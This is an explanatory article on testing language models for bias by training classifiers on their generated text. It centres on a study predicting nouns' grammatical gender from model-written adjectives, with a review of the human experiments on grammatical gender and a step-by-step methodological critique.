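# Training a classifier on a language model's text to test the model for bias: what its accuracy shows

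## What is the method, and what is it meant to show?

An output classifier is a small statistical program that predicts a fact about a thing or a person from text a language model wrote about them. To test a model for bias, researchers ask it to describe many *targets*, which may be objects or people from different groups. They then use the classifier to predict an *attribute* of each target, such as a noun's grammatical gender or a person's race, from the description alone. If the predictions are right more often than chance would explain, the model's descriptions differ systematically between kinds of target. It is harder to tell what that difference is and whether it counts as bias.

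The word for "bridge" is masculine in Spanish (*puente*) and feminine in German (*Brücke*). A researcher asks a language model to list adjectives describing each word, in that word's own language. The Spanish list might include the words for "strong" and "sturdy", and the German list the words for "elegant" and "beautiful". The researcher then gives a classifier only the adjectives, and the classifier predicts whether the noun is masculine or feminine.

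A single noun, such as "bridge", is not enough for the test, since any two lists will differ somehow. The test needs hundreds or thousands of nouns, usually from one language at a time, and is judged by how often the classifier guesses correctly across all of them. Mihaylov and Shtedritski (2024) ran the experiment in ten languages in *What an Elegant Bridge*.

### Where the words come from

A language model is a program that computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next, given the text so far. After "The bridge is", it might give "old" a probability of 4% and "edible" close to zero. To produce text, the program picks a word at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next one. This is called *sampling*, and it is why the same request can produce a different answer each time.

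A single answer is therefore a poor guide to the model. To estimate how likely the model is to use a word, researchers repeat the request many times and count how often the word appears. The estimate holds only for the sampling settings they chose. In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, a survey of bias measures, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) warn that changing these settings can make the same measure give contradictory results on the same data.

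With probabilities in hand, the word *association* gets a fairly exact meaning. It is a difference in how likely a model is to use a word, depending on an attribute of the target. Gallegos and colleagues write the absence of association between social groups as an equation that has to hold for every neutral word *w*:

P(*w* | A) = P(*w* | B)

A and B are the two groups, and P(*w* | A) is the probability of the word given group A. A common score for how far the two probabilities are from equal is the logarithm of their ratio, log [P(*w* | A) / P(*w* | B)], which also appears in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). The score is zero when the word is equally likely for both groups. If "elegant" appeared in 6% of descriptions of feminine nouns and 3% of descriptions of masculine ones, the ratio would be 2 and the score, using base 2, would be 1. An output classifier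 does something similar for all the words at once, and it learns by itself which words to weigh.

### The attribute: gender in grammar, groups in law

Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes. In *Number of Genders*, Corbett defines it by agreement, meaning that a language has gender only if other words take different forms depending on the noun they go with. Kibort and Corbett, in *Gender*, use the linguist Charles Hockett's older definition of genders as noun classes "reflected in the behavior of associated words". In Spanish, for example, a pretty bridge is *un puente bonito*, but a pretty house is *una casa bonita*. Spanish has two genders, and German adds a neuter. Gender often follows sex for nouns that name people, but not for most other nouns. The German word for bridge, for example, is feminine.

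Grammatical agreement is a problem for the method because a classifier can identify a noun as feminine from the last letter of *bonita*, regardless of how the model describes houses. Such an ending is a *lexical artefact*, a trace in the text that reveals the attribute even if the model associates no meaning with that attribute. Mihaylov and Shtedritski translated the adjectives into English, where they have no gender, to remove this shortcut.

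When the targets are people, the attribute is usually a *protected attribute*, meaning a characteristic such as sex or race on which the law widely prohibits unequal treatment. Gallegos and colleagues give a longer list from United States law, which includes age, disability, national origin, religion and sexual orientation. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (Wang, Clark and Peña, 2026), an audit of models that answer library users' questions, extends the term to characteristics that are "legally or ethically sensitive".

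Grammatical gender is a property of nouns, not a protected attribute. English uses the word "gender" for both the class of a noun and a fact about a person, which makes a finding about grammatical gender sound more like a finding about people's gender than it is.

### How the classifier learns to guess

A classifier works on numbers, so the words must first be converted into numbers. One way is to use *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. "Sturdy" and "solid" have similar embeddings, so a classifier that has learned to connect "sturdy" with masculine nouns will tend to do the same with "solid", even if "solid" never appeared in training. Mihaylov and Shtedritski used embeddings. Wang and colleagues instead scored each response on fifty frequent words, giving more weight to words that are distinctive of that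 response. These scores make it easier to trace a guess back to a particular word, but they contain no information about which words have similar meanings.

To train the classifier, the researcher gives it descriptions with the right answers, and a procedure adjusts its internal weights until its guesses fit those answers. A good fit on these examples proves very little, because a classifier with enough weights can memorise them. So the researcher keeps some targets out of training. The examples used for training are the *training set*, those kept back are the *test set*, and *accuracy* is the share of the test set that the classifier gets right.

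A classifier's accuracy should be compared with the score it could get without using the text. With equal numbers of masculine and feminine nouns, random guessing scores 50%. But if 70% of the nouns are masculine, always answering "masculine" scores 70%, which is called the *majority baseline*. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for unequal class sizes by averaging the accuracies on each class. Always answering "masculine" gets 100% of the masculine nouns right and 0% of the feminine ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

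Statisticians had this idea well before anyone applied it to chatbots. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, trace it to work by Friedman in 2003 and treat it as a general way to test whether two samples come from the same source. A researcher labels the items in one sample 0 and those in the other 1, shuffles them together, splits them into a training set and a test set, trains a classifier on the first, and measures its accuracy on the second. If the two sources are identical, the labels are random, and the number of correct guesses in *n* test items behaves like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a fair coin. Accuracy then varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*). That is 5 percentage points for 100 test items and 1 point for 2,500, so a score of 53% is hard to attribute to chance in the larger test but unremarkable in the smaller one.

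### Two neighbouring methods

Output classifiers are easy to confuse with *representation probes*, especially since Mihaylov and Shtedritski themselves speak of "probing" the bias of models. A representation probe is also a classifier, but its input is the model's embeddings or its activations, the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes a text. In the simplest case, described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the probe multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds a constant, and turns the result into a prediction.

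A probe can find information that never appears in the model's text, which is both a strength and a weakness. Any model that writes correct Spanish must keep track somewhere that *puente* is masculine, or it could not produce *el puente*. A probe would very likely find this information, but that would not show whether the model picks different adjectives because of it. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the technique, Belinkov (2021) explains that a probe can show a correlation between the activations and a property, but not that the model uses the property in its predictions. Barez and colleagues add that the information may just be left over from an earlier stage of processing.

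An output classifier uses only the model's text, so researchers don't have to link the model's internals to what it writes. It also works on commercial models whose internals outsiders can't access. However, it misses anything the model has stored but did not express in response to the particular request.

The other related method is to count how often words from a prepared list, such as slurs or known stereotypes, occur in the descriptions of each group. One such measure, HONEST, which Gallegos and colleagues describe, gives the proportion of a model's sentence completions that contain words from a lexicon of hurtful terms. Counting doesn't require training a classifier, and anyone can check the count. A positive result is fairly easy to interpret because someone decided beforehand that the listed words were bad.

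A word list misses anything nobody thought to put on it. Gallegos and colleagues point out that a biased sentence can consist entirely of words that are harmless on their own. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) asked models to describe imaginary people, and they argue that some of the worst patterns consist of praise. Their best-known example is the "strong, resilient Black woman", a compliment that can make hardship look normal. An output classifier needs no list and would pick up "resilient" as readily as an insult. But it would pick up a harmless difference just as readily, and its accuracy would not show which kind it had found.

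(Surveys also speak of "classifier metrics" for something else again. There, a ready-made program scores each text for toxicity or sentiment, and the researcher compares the scores between groups. That program predicts a quality of the text. An output classifier predicts who or what the text is about.)

### Three claims

Studies that use output classifiers tend to run together three claims, each stronger than the one before:

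1. The generated words carry information about the attribute.
2. The model links the attribute itself to those words.
3. The link is a social stereotype, or does harm.

Each step needs its own evidence, but it is easy to move from one to the next without it. Mihaylov and Shtedritski write of adjectives that are "predictive of gender", which is the claim about information, but their title calls the models "biased". An early version of the library audit, *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025), describes the classifier stage as "detecting bias". Wang and colleagues are more careful in the 2026 version, where they use the classifier to detect systematic differences in word choice, then examine the words responsible in a second stage to address the question of bias.

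Accuracy can directly support only the claim about information. That claim can be stated exactly using *mutual information*, the number of bits of information that one variable gives about another. If half the nouns are masculine and half feminine, learning a noun's gender gives one bit. If the adjectives are unrelated to gender, they give zero bits about it, and no classifier can beat chance except by luck. So if a classifier beats chance on the test set by more than luck, the mutual information is above zero, though it may be only slightly above. By a standard result in information theory, a true accuracy of 60% on balanced classes guarantees only about 0.03 bits.

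If the classifier fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the test set may have been too small or the classifier too simple to detect the pattern. Wang and colleagues also note that two responses can be indistinguishable in wording even though one is less accurate or less helpful, so they call their test a necessary first screen but not a sufficient one.

To show that the words are linked to the attribute itself, and don't just carry information about it, a researcher has to rule out other reasons the words might predict it. One is lexical artefacts. Another is a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the attribute and the words, and so links them without either affecting the other. For example, German nouns ending in *-heit*, such as *Freiheit* (freedom) and *Schönheit* (beauty), are feminine and mostly name abstract qualities. A model that calls freedom "precious" and a hammer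 "heavy" is responding to what the nouns mean, but a classifier could learn from such cases to associate "precious" with feminine nouns.

The natural remedy is to keep the meaning constant while the gender changes, which is why *opposite-gender nouns* are attractive. These are translations of one another that have different genders, such as Spanish *puente* and German *Brücke*, which both mean "bridge". Keeping other factors constant is easier in studies of people. Wang and colleagues put different names under library enquiries drawn from the same templates, so the sender's apparent sex or race was unrelated to the question. Researchers can't reassign the gender of the Spanish word for bridge in the same way.

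An accuracy score can't establish whether a link is a stereotype or a harm, because that is partly a question of values. Gallegos and colleagues define social bias as disparate treatment or outcomes between groups that arise from historical and structural imbalances of power. They also warn that a difference in wording may reflect real and harmless knowledge about a group. If a model mentions Ramadan more often when it describes a Muslim household, that association is probably not objectionable.

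Researchers disagree even about what "stereotype" means. Gallegos and colleagues define stereotypes as negative generalisations. Cheng and colleagues define them as traits, including flattering ones, that people broadly associate with a group in ways that reinforce existing hierarchies. A portrait of a resilient woman could count as a stereotype under the second definition but not the first.

The link to harm is even weaker for nouns, because a description can't harm a bridge. Mihaylov and Shtedritski suggest that harm could arise indirectly, when a model compares a person to an object or translates such a comparison into another language. This may be true, but showing it would require a study of how models write about people.

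## Do people describe objects differently according to grammatical gender?

The bridge example comes from an experiment on people that the psychologists Lera Boroditsky, Lauren Schmidt and Webb Phillips reported in 2003. They were testing *linguistic relativity*, the idea that the language people speak affects how they think. Native speakers of German or Spanish who also knew English wrote down, in English, the first three adjectives that came to mind for each of 24 nouns. According to Scientific American's *A Way with Words*, outside observers then judged which adjectives were masculine and which were feminine.

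Boroditsky's encyclopedia article *Linguistic Relativity* (2003) gives the two examples that made the experiment famous. The word for "key" is masculine in German and feminine in Spanish. German speakers were more likely to call a key "hard", "heavy" or "jagged", and Spanish speakers to call it "golden", "lovely" or "tiny". The word for "bridge" is feminine in German and masculine in Spanish, and the pattern reversed. German speakers offered "elegant", "fragile" and "slender", and Spanish speakers "strong", "sturdy" and "towering". Boroditsky concluded that "even a small fluke of grammar" can affect how people think about things.

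Using English kept gendered endings out of the answers and gave both groups the same test. Boroditsky told Scientific American that a test may not stay the same when it is translated. But using English also made the claim more ambitious, because the experiment works only if the gender of *Brücke* affects what German speakers think about bridges even while they are speaking a language without grammatical gender.

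### Why the nouns have opposite genders

Comparing masculine with feminine nouns in a single language would leave meaning as a confounder, because a noun's gender is partly related to what it names. *Sex, Syntax, and Semantics* (Boroditsky and Schmidt, 2000) found that English speakers' intuitions about the gender of animals, though not of artefacts, tended to match the genders of the animals' names in Spanish and German. English speakers can't have learned this from English grammar, so some of the match must come from the animals themselves or from shared ideas about them.

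Opposite-gender nouns remove this influence by subtraction. Suppose that raters score every description from feminine (1) to masculine (7), and that a score is the sum of three parts: what the object is like, how the speakers of that language tend to describe things in general, and the effect of gender. Call the general difference between Spanish and German speakers *h*, and the effect of a noun being masculine rather than feminine *g*. Then:

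- bridge: Spanish score − German score = *h* + *g*
- key: Spanish score − German score = *h* − *g*

Each line compares bridges with bridges or keys with keys, so the object's own contribution cancels out. Subtracting the second line from the first also removes *h* and leaves 2*g*. If the Spanish descriptions scored 0.4 points higher than the German ones for bridges and 0.2 points lower for keys, 2*g* would be 0.6 and *g* would be 0.3.

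This is a good design, but it relies on the translations meaning the same thing. If Spanish speakers happen to picture a motorway viaduct and German speakers a footbridge, that difference is included in *g*. Over many nouns, such differences should roughly cancel, provided nobody picked the nouns because they looked promising. Two vivid examples can't show whether that happened. The researchers never published the full study, and *The influence of grammatical gender on cognition* (Fatemi, Mertins and Schroeder, 2025) notes that the 2003 report of the adjective task included no statistical analyses.

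### The attempts to repeat it

Mickan, Schiefke and Stefanowitsch (2014), in *Key is a llave is a Schlüssel*, tried to reproduce the result with a word-association task like the original and with a primed lexical decision task, which measures how quickly people recognise a word after seeing a related one. Neither task reproduced the effect. They suspected that the original result came from an undocumented detail of the procedure or from a statistical accident.

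In a companion experiment from 2003, Phillips and Boroditsky asked bilinguals to rate how similar pictures of objects were to pictures of men and women. Boroditsky reported that both German and Spanish speakers found grammatically feminine objects more similar to women, even when a second task kept them from silently naming the objects. In 2022 Elpers, Jensen and Holmes repeated the picture task with large samples, and they preregistered their methods and analysis before collecting any data. Mahajan and Durgin (2025) recount in *A conceptual replication of an implicit test of grammatical gender effects* that this repeat produced little evidence of an effect.

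One part of the older work did replicate. English speakers who learned two invented articles, "sou" and "oos", for two lists of words afterwards sorted the objects in line with gender. But some of them could say what the experimenters were looking for, and Elpers and colleagues thought this probably explained the result. The same worry applies to many experiments in this area, because people who read nouns in their own gendered language and then judge masculinity may be consulting the grammar. Samuel and colleagues raised this possibility in a sceptical 2019 review of the field.

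Mahajan and Durgin tried to avoid the problem by never mentioning masculinity. They revisited a 1993 experiment in which Toshi Konishi had students in Germany and Mexico rate nouns on scales such as weak to strong. Psychologists combine such scales into a score for *potency*, roughly the size and strength that people attribute to a thing. People tend to rate men as more potent than women, and Konishi reported higher potency scores for nouns that were masculine in the rater's language.

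Mahajan and Durgin used a program for most of the noun selection so that their own expectations would not influence it. The program took the 4,000 most frequent English nouns, translated them with two services, dropped those for which the services gave different results, and kept those with opposite genders in German and Spanish. The researchers then removed six unsuitable words, leaving 82. In the first experiment, 95 German speakers and 99 Spanish speakers rated the nouns in English. They rated nouns that were masculine in their native language slightly *lower* in potency, and the odds against the predicted effect were 24.5 to 1.

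The second experiment was closer to Konishi's. 149 German speakers and 164 Spanish speakers rated the nouns in their own languages, and some of them rated the words for "man" and "woman" first, which should have brought gender to mind. The effect was still almost exactly zero, with odds of 8 to 1 in favour of no effect. The Spanish ratings did not group into a clean potency score as planned, but averaging the scales meant to measure potency, as Konishi had done, still gave odds of 7.3 to 1 in favour of no effect, so this problem doesn't change the conclusion.

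Adjectives can express more than potency, and a person could find a bridge more elegant without finding it any weaker. Still, two of the scales in the first experiment ran from weak to strong and from fragile to sturdy, the same contrasts that made the bridge example striking.

### When the objects are not the same

Fatemi and colleagues report the clearest recent evidence for an effect, using a task much like the original one. They showed pictures to 74 German speakers and 65 speakers of Farsi, which has no grammatical gender, and asked for the first three adjectives that came to mind. Other speakers of each language, 166 in all, rated the adjectives from 1 (very feminine) to 7 (very masculine). In German, the first adjectives people gave for feminine nouns scored 0.43 points lower than those for masculine nouns (p = 0.023), but the second and third adjectives showed no significant difference.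 Fatemi and colleagues report no such effect in Farsi and conclude that German grammar was responsible.

This is hard to accept given Fatemi and colleagues' own Farsi results. As a control, they sorted the Farsi descriptions by the gender of the German nouns and fitted the same statistical model. The estimated difference was 0.66 points (p = 0.021), larger than the difference for German. The claim that Farsi shows no effect rests on follow-up comparisons that did not reach significance. The researchers attribute the Farsi result to possible variability in the choice of nouns, but that could also explain the German result.

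The nouns seem the more likely cause. This experiment did not use opposite-gender nouns, and some of its targets were animals. The feminine targets included a flower, a pigeon and a lamp, and the masculine targets included a dog, a bus and a fence. People everywhere may well describe flowers in more feminine terms than buses.

Ratings of Czech words give a rough estimate of how much meaning contributes. Czech speakers rated how masculine or feminine the meanings of 800 words were on a seven-point scale. For inanimate things, they rated grammatically feminine nouns about 0.52 points more feminine than masculine ones. When 990 Czech speakers rated the English translations, the gap was 0.34. Among English speakers, who could not rely on Czech gender, it was 0.13. This last gap must come from meaning. For instance, "moustache" is a masculine noun in Czech, and people associate moustaches with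 men in English too. The gaps were much larger for animals, at 1.44, 1.18 and 0.38 points respectively.

The remaining difference for inanimate things seems to depend on asking people about gender directly. In a quicker and less direct task, 366 Czech speakers and 240 English speakers saw a picture and then chose which of two faces they associated with it. The gender of the Czech noun still affected the choice for animals, but it had no detectable effect for inanimate objects.

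### Thirty-six nouns and 432 people

Flint and Ivanova, in *Testing a Distributional Account of Grammatical Gender Effects on Semantic Gender Perception* (2024), combined the opposite-gender design with a theory of how grammatical gender might affect a word's meaning. In Spanish text, the words around the masculine noun *puente* differ from those around a feminine noun. If people learn what words mean partly from the words around them, masculine nouns could become closer in meaning to words associated with men. Word embeddings can be used to test this because a program computes them from the words that surround each word in text.

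In the first part of the study, which involved no human judgements about nouns, Flint and Ivanova took 36 concrete nouns with opposite genders in Spanish and German and measured how close their embeddings were to those of "man" and "woman". They used *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. In both languages, masculine nouns were closer to "man" and feminine nouns were closer to "woman". As a control, they measured English embeddings of the same nouns and found no difference between those that are masculine in Spanish and those that are masculine in German.

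"Man" and "woman" are nouns with a gender in Spanish and German, so some of this closeness may be purely grammatical, and the comparison with adjectives is more informative. Flint and Ivanova collected adjectives whose embeddings lay near "man" or "woman" and had people rate how masculine or feminine each one was. Because the embeddings alone were unreliable (they put "patriarchal" on the English feminine list), the researchers kept only the adjectives that the raters also found clearly masculine or feminine. They included both forms of Spanish adjectives that have two, so that a matching ending could not produce the result. The nouns were again closer to the adjectives that fitted their gender, but the German effect was about a quarter the size of the Spanish one (0.005 against 0.02). With a second kind of embedding, from the language model BERT, the Spanish effect remained and the German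 results were mixed.

In the second part, people saw a noun on each trial with two adjectives, one associated with men and one with women, and picked the one they would use to describe the noun. The final sample had 140 English speakers, 149 Spanish speakers and 143 German speakers, each tested in their own language. Six adjectives of each kind made 36 possible pairs. Each version of the survey matched each pair with one noun, and the matching differed across the six versions.

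Spanish speakers chose the adjective that matched the noun's gender more often than expected from the English control (p ≤ 0.001). German speakers showed the same tendency, but it wasn't statistically significant. Because the nouns meant the same things in all three languages, differences between the objects can't explain the Spanish result, though they could explain Fatemi and colleagues' result.

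Flint and Ivanova then tested whether the embeddings could account for people's choices. For each trial, they added the cosine similarity between the noun and each adjective to the statistical model. In all three languages, including English, people tended to pick the adjective that was more similar to the noun by this measure. In Spanish, the noun's gender still had an effect after similarity was included, shrinking only from 0.48 to 0.38 on the model's scale (p = 0.003). Flint and Ivanova suggest that the embeddings may not fully capture which words are used together, or that gender may affect people's choices in some other way.

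The Spanish adjectives suggest a more ordinary explanation. They included *masculino* and *femenino*, which are also the names of the grammatical genders. A Spanish speaker choosing between *femenino* and *macho* for *llave* ("key") could pick *femenino* because the noun is grammatically feminine, without thinking of keys as womanly. *Masculino*, *femenino* or both appeared in 11 of the 36 pairs. An analysis without those pairs would show how much of the effect depends on them.

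The German result is weak evidence in the other direction. The German adjectives associated with men included the words for "dying" and "high-tech", which are odd descriptions of a bridge or the moon, and Flint and Ivanova acknowledge that their materials may have obscured an effect. With similarity in the model, the estimate for German was 0.07 with a standard error of 0.16, which is compatible both with no effect and with one about as large as the Spanish effect. So the experiment doesn't establish that Spanish and German speakers differ.

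### From people to models

These experiments suggest that grammatical gender has at most a small effect on how people describe inanimate things. The evidence for an effect is strongest when Spanish speakers work in Spanish and choose explicitly between masculine and feminine adjectives, and it is weak when people work in English or rate strength and size. If a classifier could easily predict a noun's gender from adjectives that people had written, the most likely explanations would be the noun's meaning and the form of the words, rather than a habit of thinking of objects as male or female.

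A language model could still behave differently, because it learns from text and not from people's answers in experiments. Writers and artists do things that few participants do when asked for three adjectives, such as turning death or the moon into a person. Mahajan and Durgin cite a survey of European art in which the sex of such figures matched the noun's grammatical gender in 78% of cases. A model trained on literature of the same kind could pick up associations that hardly show when people describe a key. Flint and Ivanova's embeddings already hint at such a gap, since they showed a gender effect in German where the German speakers' choices showed no significant one. (Counts of which adjectives accompany which nouns in large collections of text have given mixed results.)

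A model's training data may also include accounts of the experiment. The lists of adjectives for "key" and "bridge" have circulated for more than twenty years, so a model that calls a bridge elegant in German could be repeating them. This would affect at most the few nouns made famous by the experiment, which is another reason to test many nouns.

A classifier given thousands of nouns and many descriptions of each might detect an effect too small to show up with 36 nouns. But Mihaylov and Shtedritski had their models describe each noun in its own language, as Flint and Ivanova did with people, whereas Boroditsky's bilinguals answered in English. Even a clear result from the models would therefore not test her original claim that the grammatical gender of one language affects how its speakers describe objects in another.

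## How does the method work, step by step?

Mihaylov and Shtedritski began with lists of common nouns in Bulgarian, Czech, French, German, Greek, Hindi, Italian, Latvian, Portuguese and Spanish. They then made a choice at each step up to the final test, and some of those choices affect what a good score would mean.

### The nouns

The researchers took the German and Spanish nouns from blog posts that list frequent words with their genders. For the other eight languages, they took nouns from Wiktionary and kept those with the same English translation as one of the common German or Spanish words. This filter removed rare words, which a small model might describe badly. It also made the ten lists cover largely the same things, which matters for any test of transfer between languages.

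The lists range from 830 nouns in Hindi to 2,919 in Italian, with about 18,000 in all. They contain no neuter nouns, because six of the ten languages have no neuter. Including them would have given German three classes, with chance accuracy at 33%, and a classifier trained on German could have labeled Spanish nouns neuter, a gender Spanish doesn't have. The German list therefore lacks everyday words such as *Haus* (house) and *Buch* (book).

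Some lists are unbalanced; masculine nouns make up 76% of the Italian one, for example. The published paper states that the researchers subsampled the nouns to get equal numbers of each gender. The July 2024 preprint by Mihaylov and Shtedritski lacks that sentence but has the same results. The overall Italian accuracy also fits a test set that was about three-quarters masculine, so the researchers may have balanced only the training nouns.

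### The adjectives

The researchers asked the model, in the noun's own language, to describe the noun with adjectives separated by commas. Two worked examples came before the request. In the English version, the adjectives for "bottle" include "sleek", "elegant" and "fragile", and those for "stone" include "strong", "solid" and "sturdy". The researchers translated this prompt into the other languages.

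These examples were an unfortunate choice, because "elegant", "fragile", "strong" and "sturdy" are all words Boroditsky reported for bridges. In Spanish this may not matter much, since *botella* and *piedra* are both feminine. But the usual German words are *die Flasche* (feminine) and *der Stein* (masculine), so a German prompt using them would pair a feminine noun with "elegant" and a masculine noun with "sturdy". The same is true of the usual words in Bulgarian, Czech, Hindi and Latvian. Language models readily imitate patterns in their prompts, so the prompt could have created some of the association. Two examples probably wouldn't have a large effect, but rerunning the experiment with different ones would have been an easy check.

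The Spanish examples also describe *botella* with masculine forms such as *liso* (smooth) and *delgado* (thin), although agreement requires *lisa* and *delgada*. The list starts with *vidrio*, the noun "glass", so the model's answers may have included nouns as well as adjectives.

The researchers sampled 50 lists for each noun from Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama-2-7B. This gave roughly 900,000 lists per model. They don't report the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most likely words. At a very low temperature, the 50 lists for a noun would be almost identical.

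The settings used to generate the text can change the classifier's accuracy. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés for people with male or female names, then trained a classifier to predict the gender of the name from the text. They tested three sizes of the open model Qwen 3. Letting the model choose each token (a word or piece of a word) from the 64 most likely instead of the 20 most likely lowered the classifier's accuracy by about two percentage points at every size.

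### From counts to weights

For each noun, the frequency of an adjective *a* is the share of lists that contain it:

f(*a*) = (1/N) Σⱼ 1(*a* ∈ Aⱼ)

N is the number of lists, here 50, and Aⱼ is the *j*-th list. The term 1(*a* ∈ Aⱼ) equals 1 if the adjective is in that list and 0 if it isn't. The researchers kept the 50 most frequent adjectives for each noun. They then replaced each frequency with a weight, explaining only that this gave "a better scaling":

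w(*a*) = −30 / log f(*a*)

With natural logarithms, the weights are as follows.

| Lists containing the adjective (out of 50) | Frequency f | Weight w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 13.0 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 43.3 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 134.4 |
| 49 | 0.98 | 1,485 |
| 50 | 1.00 | undefined |

An adjective in 40 lists gets about ten times the weight of one in 5 lists, close to the eightfold difference in frequency. Near the top of the scale, weight rises much faster than frequency. Going from 40 lists to 49 multiplies the weight by eleven. An adjective in 49 lists would outweigh the other 49 adjectives combined if each of those appeared in 5 lists.

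If an adjective appears in all 50 lists, the logarithm is zero and the formula divides by zero. This could easily happen, for example with "cold" in the lists for "ice". The paper doesn't explain what the researchers did then. Using the plain frequency would have avoided the problem and kept any single adjective from dominating.

### Translation and embeddings

The researchers translated the adjectives with Google Translate, mainly to remove gendered endings, but also to let one classifier work across all ten languages. They could instead have reduced each adjective to its dictionary form in its own language, as Leininger and colleagues did with the words in their résumés. Translation puts another system between the language model and the classifier, and that system can mistranslate words. German *leicht*, for example, can mean "light" or "easy", and a list of adjectives gives little context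 to show which is meant.

Translation can also merge different words into one, but the formula, as written, counts adjectives in the original language. Suppose the model uses *bonito* in 20 lists for a noun and *bonita* in 20 others, and both become "pretty". Each form has a weight of 32.7, so "pretty" contributes about 65, less than half of the 134 it would get from one form used in 40 lists. Adjective inflection could therefore still affect the numbers, unless the researchers added up the counts after translating.

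Next, they looked up each English adjective in GloVe, a published set of word embeddings. The input to the classifier is the weighted sum of these embeddings:

x = Σᵢ w(*a*ᵢ) e(*a*ᵢ)

Here e(*a*) is the embedding of adjective *a*, and the sum runs over the noun's 50 adjectives. Real embeddings have dozens or hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose "solid" is (3, 1), "delicate" is (1, 3) and "polished" is (2, 2). A noun described as "solid" and "delicate", each with weight 1, gets the input (4, 4). A noun described only as "polished", with weight 2, also gets (4, 4). The classifier can't distinguish these two nouns, and nobody could recover the adjectives from the sum.

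A *bag of words* avoids this loss by giving every word its own position in the input. Cheng and colleagues used one containing each word's relative frequency to train classifiers to tell apart descriptions of different groups of people. But such a classifier can't apply what it learns about "sturdy" to "solid". With only one or two thousand nouns per language and a large vocabulary of adjectives, many words would occur with too few nouns for the classifier to learn much about them, so it is reasonable to use embeddings instead.

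GloVe affects which patterns are easy for the classifier to learn, though it can't add information about a noun's gender that the adjectives lack. GloVe's embeddings reflect how people use English, including which adjectives they tend to use for women or men. If the language model described feminine nouns with words that English writers often use about women, a classifier could learn that pattern from relatively few examples.

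Another option is a *sentence embedding*, a single list of numbers that a neural network computes from the whole description. It can capture word order and negation, which matter in a paragraph but hardly at all in a list of adjectives. If the text is untranslated, the embedding could also reintroduce grammatical gender into the input.

### The classifier

The last component is a neural network with two layers. In a typical network of this kind, the first layer multiplies the input by a table of learned weights, adds constants, and sets negative results to zero. The second layer combines what is left into a probability *p* that the noun is, say, masculine:

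h = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₂·h + b₂)))

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the *cross-entropy*, which for each noun is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct gender. It is about 0.11 if that probability is 90% and 2.3 if it is 10%, so confident mistakes increase it the most.

Logistic regression is the simpler alternative. It has no first layer and computes *p* directly from a weighted sum of the inputs. With a bag of words, each weight belongs to one word, and anyone can read off which words push the guess in which direction. Leininger and colleagues chose logistic regression for this reason and added a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. For résumés written by GPT-4o-mini, the classifier kept only about five words on average. One of them was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker, which pointed towards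 a female name in all 30 repetitions of the analysis. (A weight of zero doesn't prove that a word is irrelevant. If two words usually appear together, the penalty may keep one and drop the other.)

Logistic regression would have been readable with GloVe too. If θ is the list of learned weights, the classifier's score is

θ·x = Σᵢ w(*a*ᵢ) (θ·e(*a*ᵢ))

plus a constant. Each adjective makes a separate contribution, so the researchers could have ranked every adjective by how masculine or feminine the classifier treated it. In the two-layer network, the effect of one adjective depends on which others accompany it, and no such fixed ranking exists.

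A more flexible classifier isn't necessarily more accurate. Wang and colleagues used three classifiers to predict a library user's sex from Llama-3.1's replies, giving each the same 50 words. For questions to academic libraries, a method that combines many small decision trees scored 5.8 percentage points above chance and logistic regression scored 3.6. A neural network scored 1.9, which was not statistically significant, so they would have missed the pattern if they had used only that classifier.

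Mihaylov and Shtedritski also give a measure that is easy to interpret, but it doesn't come from the classifier. For each adjective, they calculated what share of the nouns it described were masculine. An adjective used for 30 masculine and 10 feminine nouns would score 0.75. In Spanish, "dedicated" and "brave" went mostly with masculine nouns, and "intricate" and "desolate" mostly with feminine ones. These scores show which adjectives are used more with one gender, but the classifier may rely on other words.

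### Training and testing

The researchers trained on 90% of the nouns in each language and tested on the other 10%. With the full lists, that leaves 83 test nouns in Hindi and 292 in Italian. *Cross-validation* would have made better use of the data. It splits the nouns into, say, ten parts and trains ten classifiers, each tested on a different part and trained on the rest, so every noun is tested once. Wang and colleagues did this with five parts, and Leininger and colleagues repeated their split 30 times.

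Repeated splits also show how much the score depends on which items land in the test set. Closely related items must stay on the same side of each split. Leininger and colleagues had 40 résumés for each of 30 job-seekers' profiles, and those 40 differed only in the name given to the model and what the model then wrote. They put all the résumés from one profile in either the training set or the test set, so that the classifier couldn't benefit from recognising a profile.

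Choosing between versions of the method can also inflate the score. Mihaylov and Shtedritski's remark about better scaling suggests that they tried at least one other weighting, but they don't explain how they chose the weighting or the size of the network. If they compared the options by accuracy on the test nouns, the final score would be somewhat too high, because they would have chosen the method partly for how well it did on those nouns. Researchers usually avoid this by making such choices using only the training data, as Leininger and colleagues did when they set the strength of their penalty.

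### Do the nouns include people?

The paper is unclear about whether its main results include nouns for people. According to an appendix, the researchers excluded animate nouns, such as "uncle", "cashier" and "engineer", from their datasets in all languages. They were following *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns* (2020), which looked for links between gender and adjectives in large collections of text. But the appendix also contains a repeat of the main experiment, captioned as the version "without jobs/mother/father etc.", which implies that the main version included such nouns.

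The caption is probably right, since repeating the experiment without people would make little sense if they were already missing. "Brave" and "dedicated" also sound more like words for soldiers and nurses than for furniture.

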